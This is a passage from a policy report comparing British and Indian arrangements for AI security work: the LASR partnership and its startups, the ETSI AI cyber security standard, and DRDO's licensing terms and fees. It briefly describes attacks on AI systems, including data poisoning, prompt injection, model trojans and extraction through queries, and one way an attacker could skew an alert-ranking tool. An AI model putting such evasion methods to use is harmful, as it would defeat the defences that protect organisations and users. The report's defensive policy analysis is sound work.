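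Under Michael's reporting system, developers may also have less legal protection if they report to his own department than if they sent the same facts to CISA, because the 2015 law doesn't allow a protected reporting channel at the Defense Department. Routing the reports through CISA would avoid this problem while the law remains in force.

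## British and Indian arrangements for sharing AI security work

American agencies give away much of their software for testing AI. The British government instead supports small firms that develop their own AI security products, and it has helped turn its advice to industry into a European standard. India's military research agency develops technology in its own laboratories and charges most companies for licences to make and sell it.

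### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference in November 2024. LASR is a partnership of existing organisations. According to Brian Sims in Security Matters magazine, its official partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

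LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes what the other partners do. The University of Oxford studies AI security, supply chains and how prepared countries are for cyberattacks. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, does research for national security. Queen's University Belfast helps companies develop and demonstrate security products that use AI. Plexal, an innovation company in London, finds and works with the firms that take part. LASR deals with threats "to and from AI", so only some of its work concerns attacks on AI systems.

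The partnership started with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). The Pentagon requested roughly the same amount for a single year of DARPA's GARD programme. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* calls the funding model "catalytic" because the government expects its money to attract more from industry. Cisco has since co-sponsored LASR programmes with the government, but the announcements do not give the size of its contribution.

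A small British company usually joins by answering a call on a set topic. The first programme, LASR Validate, took applications until February 2025 and chose six companies. LASR (2024) put them in touch with researchers, officials and firms that use AI in high-stakes settings, so they could test their assumptions before trying to sell anything. In its next call, LASR (2025) asked for ways to stop impostors from joining a network of AI agents, to let agents use confidential data safely, and to protect the platforms they run on. Cisco promised the participants funding, mentoring, a secure testbed and a workspace in London. A company can also send LASR a short description of its system, data set or scenario at any time, and LASR will consider whether it fits the research.

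A later call, on the AI supply chain, produced a group of three companies. Four of the nine companies in the first and third groups describe products that could detect or prevent the attacks covered here.

| Company | Product | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Syncrosis | A platform that checks data continuously and blocks malicious inputs | Poisoning and prompt injection |
| Secure Agentics | A monitor that steps in when an AI agent behaves in unintended ways | Prompt injection that has already changed an agent's behaviour |
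| Tikos Technologies | Software that traces activity inside a model | Possibly trojans |
| eCora | A sealed container for running software on untrusted machines | Theft of a model file |

The sealed container would not stop a customer from extracting the model through queries, since the model still has to answer them. Another of the nine firms, Pytilia, is working on the false positives that AI models produce. Its software learns from analysts' feedback which alerts to put first. This could ease the base-rate problem, but an attacker who set off hundreds of harmless alerts of one kind might train the software to rank that kind last.

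Neither LASR nor Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* gives a detection rate or false positive rate for any of these products. Being chosen for a programme shows that the organisers found a company's idea promising, but buyers would still need to test the product on their own traffic or models. They should be especially careful with software that inspects a model's internals, because several TrojAI detectors failed on models that differed from those they were tuned on.

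LASR researchers at Oxford and Plexal also wrote a report that divides the AI supply chain into parts, including hardware, data flows and the settings in which companies use a model. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, presents this taxonomy as a common language for people responsible for security. A buyer could use it to ask a supplier where each part came from, but it is not a tool for detecting attacks.

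In June 2026, a minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had run a large study of poisoning that plants backdoors (UK Parliament, 2026). The minister said the institute had also carried out the largest red-team exercise on AI agents to date, which found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. The institute works with developers and the NCSC to strengthen protections, so some companies will have learned about weaknesses in their own products.

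### How a British code became a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for protecting AI systems from design to disposal. It builds on guidelines the NCSC published in November 2023. The science department consulted on a draft in summer 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. Many also wanted help applying the code, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The department therefore commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos.

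The code was voluntary, and from the start the government planned to use it as the basis for an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent body with over 900 member organisations. Suppliers that sell in several countries would rather meet one standard than a different code in each, so going through ETSI gave the British text a much better chance of wide use.

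ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure in the autumn, ETSI adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can choose whether to follow the standard, unless a customer or regulator requires it.

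ETSI kept the 13 principles and most of the wording, including a reference to "the voluntary Code" in one definition. The larger change is that buyers can use the text to set security requirements for their suppliers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires firms that work with an outside provider to check the provider's security, and recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard too. A large bank that adopts the standard could therefore write its requirements into contracts with dozens of suppliers.

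The bank would also need a way to check whether a supplier complies. ETSI is preparing a conformity assessment for this, which the minister described in June 2026 as work in progress. Until it is ready, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company meets the standard.

### What firms must log, watch for and report

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer here is anyone who creates or adapts a model, and an operator is anyone who puts it into service.

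| Activity | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operators log the actions of users and the system. Developers keep an audit trail of models, data sets and prompts, and document where public training data came from. | Developers record the web address and date of each public source, and log changes to the model's standing instructions. |
| Monitoring | Nothing specific once the system is in use | Operators analyse their logs for anomalies, break-ins and signs of poisoning. Operators and developers watch for sudden or gradual changes in performance. |
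| Reporting | Both publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws. Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell users. | The warning describes the risk, its possible effects and what to do. Both help users during and after an incident. |

An operator can therefore meet the logging requirement by keeping records that nobody reads. Requiring operators to analyse their logs would have cost small firms much more. A company that keeps good logs can still reconstruct an attack after someone else has noticed it.

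The recommended dates serve the same purpose as the provenance records in the NSA's guidance. If researchers discover that an attacker controlled a web page from May 3 to May 10, a developer that downloaded it in April can rule out that attack. ETSI expects developers to find poisoned data after training, if they find it at all.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats suits prompt injection well because developers have no complete fix for it. Under the standard, the developer of an email assistant must tell the company that runs it about this threat, and the company must tell its staff.

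ETSI does not require companies to report attacks to a government, though laws may, and it does not ask them to send threat indicators to one another. Companies must create, test and maintain an incident response plan, but they can decide whether it includes contacting the NCSC. The standard also sets no minimum detection rate, limit on false positives or fixed period for keeping logs. NIST's guidance leaves similar decisions to companies. But ETSI's firm requirements are easier to write into a contract because a buyer can ask for each one by number.

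### India's two categories of technology

India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) runs laboratories that develop technology for the armed forces, and it transfers technology that is ready for production to industry. The defence minister approved new terms for these transfers in January 2025, replacing a 2019 policy. DRDO (2025) divides its technology into two categories.

Category A is military technology whose only end users are the armed forces, the home ministry and other government agencies. Indian companies may make it in India and sell it to those users, or to other suppliers that can produce a certificate naming the end user. Category B is technology that is not security-sensitive and has both military and civilian uses. Licensees may sell it commercially in India, and abroad if the government approves the export.

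A tool for detecting attacks on AI could fall into either category. A bank and an air force might both want to find a trojan in a downloaded model, which suggests Category B. But if DRDO had tuned the detector on attacks captured from military systems, the tool could reveal which attacks the armed forces had seen, and officials might restrict it to government buyers. DRDO's chairman can later allow companies to sell a Category A technology commercially on Category B's financial terms.

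The category also determines who may apply. For Category A, resident Indian citizens must control the company and own more than half of it, which limits foreign investment to 49%. Foreign companies can license only Category B technology, with the chairman's approval. The Indian subsidiary of a foreign AI developer therefore could not license a Category A detector, even if attackers were targeting its models.

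Licences are non-exclusive, but DRDO can limit their number if a laboratory has too few staff to support many companies, if quality might suffer or if the technology is sensitive. In its procedures for applying the policy, DRDO (2025) recommends that laboratories propose more than five licences for each Category B technology. Having several suppliers would give buyers some protection if one failed. Oak Ridge's malware generator, by contrast, has one known licensee, a small start-up.

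### What a licence costs

Suppose DRDO spends 40 million rupees developing a tool that detects tampered AI models. If it puts the tool in Category A, a company normally pays 5% of the development cost, or 2 million rupees. Firms that DRDO selected to help develop or produce the technology pay nothing. In Category B, the basic fee is 20%, or 8 million rupees. If fewer than five companies express interest, DRDO asks for bids and charges the highest bid or the basic fee, whichever is greater.

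- Category A: 40 million × 0.05 = 2 million rupees
- Category B, with five or more interested companies: 40 million × 0.20 = 8 million rupees
- Category B, with three interested companies and a highest bid of 10 million: 10 million rupees

Five licences at the basic Category B fee would recover the whole development cost, which may be why the threshold is five. The licensee also pays a 2% royalty on exports and on sales in India to anyone other than the government. If it sold 30 million rupees' worth of the detector to Indian banks, it would owe 600,000 rupees.

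Small firms and start-ups that already do related development work for DRDO may get a technology they need for half the fee. Category A licensees also receive free help from the laboratory, which for this detector would be 30 working days of one person's time. Category B licensees pay for help from the first day, at 5,000 rupees a day for a scientist. Licences generally last up to ten years. Renewal is free for Category A licensees, but Category B licensees pay the same amount as their last fee.

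A fee gives a company a reason to use what it has bought. It also discourages firms that only want to test whether a detector works on their models. They can do that with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which requires an engineer's time but no fee.

### Secrecy and source code

A company that wants to study a technology before paying for it must sign a confidentiality and non-disclosure agreement. It can borrow materials or products for assessment, but must return them. If the product needs an industrial licence for defence manufacturing, the company must follow the government's security manual for such firms. Exporting the product or making it abroad requires government approval.

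DRDO also protects its software by normally giving licensees in both categories only the executable program, without the source code. Licensees can customise the program where this does not require changes to the code, and the laboratory can make deeper changes for a fee. A company that needs the source code must justify the request and get the chairman's approval. It then pays at least the full cost of developing the software, with a multiplier, and DRDO accepts no further liability.

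This arrangement suits a radar display better than a detector of attacks on AI. Suppose a bank's security supplier licenses the detector and attackers learn to evade it. The supplier might be able to lower the alarm threshold the same day, but that would produce more false positives. If the repair requires new code, the supplier has to ask the laboratory, agree a price and wait for approval. The policy also doesn't mention model weights or training data. If DRDO treated these like source code, the supplier could not retrain the detector on the new attacks either.

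Withholding the code makes it harder for an attacker to study the detector's methods, but it also stops the bank's experts from checking the code for mistakes.

The policy sets general terms and names no licensed products, so it is no evidence that any company has licensed a tool for detecting attacks on AI. It mentions artificial intelligence only as one of the fields in which selected small firms get priority support. A licence for an AI system that searches military networks for intruders would not count as a licence for such a tool, because the system could catch someone breaking into a model store but would not recognise a trojan or a poisoned data set.

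### Payment, ownership and what goes back

The table compares the Indian and British arrangements with two American routes.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the result | What the government gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| American open-source release | The agency, and any company that contributes | The authors or their employer | Usually nothing |
| American CRADA | Both sides, but the laboratory gives the company no money | Normally each side owns what its own staff invent | A free licence to use the inventions |
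| LASR programme | The government and Cisco | LASR's programme pages do not give terms | LASR's programme pages do not give terms |
| DRDO licence | DRDO first, then each licensee through fees | DRDO, including patents on improvements | Fees, any royalties, and rights to improvements |

A DRDO licence and a CRADA differ most in who owns improvements. An Indian licensee may get the exclusive right to use its improvement, but DRDO owns the patent. The company therefore has less reason to invest in better detection, since it cannot sell the patent or license it to others. DRDO's ownership also prevents a licensee from blocking the laboratory's work on the next version.

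"March-in rights" also mean something different in India, where DRDO uses the term for its right to use a technology for government purposes even after selling it outright. If a detector's owner neglected it, American march-in rights could force the owner to license it to others in industry, but DRDO's would only let the government use it.

British firms that follow the ETSI standard pay their own compliance costs and do not have to give the government any information. They can download the text, but ETSI holds the copyright, so they need permission to republish it. Anyone in the United States can normally copy NIST's guidance freely.

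DRDO's policy does not require licensees to send back examples of attacks that a product missed, although an individual licence could. For a detector, those examples could be worth more than a 2% royalty, because the laboratory could use them to improve the product for every licensee. DRDO could charge a lower fee to companies that supply them with customers' data removed.
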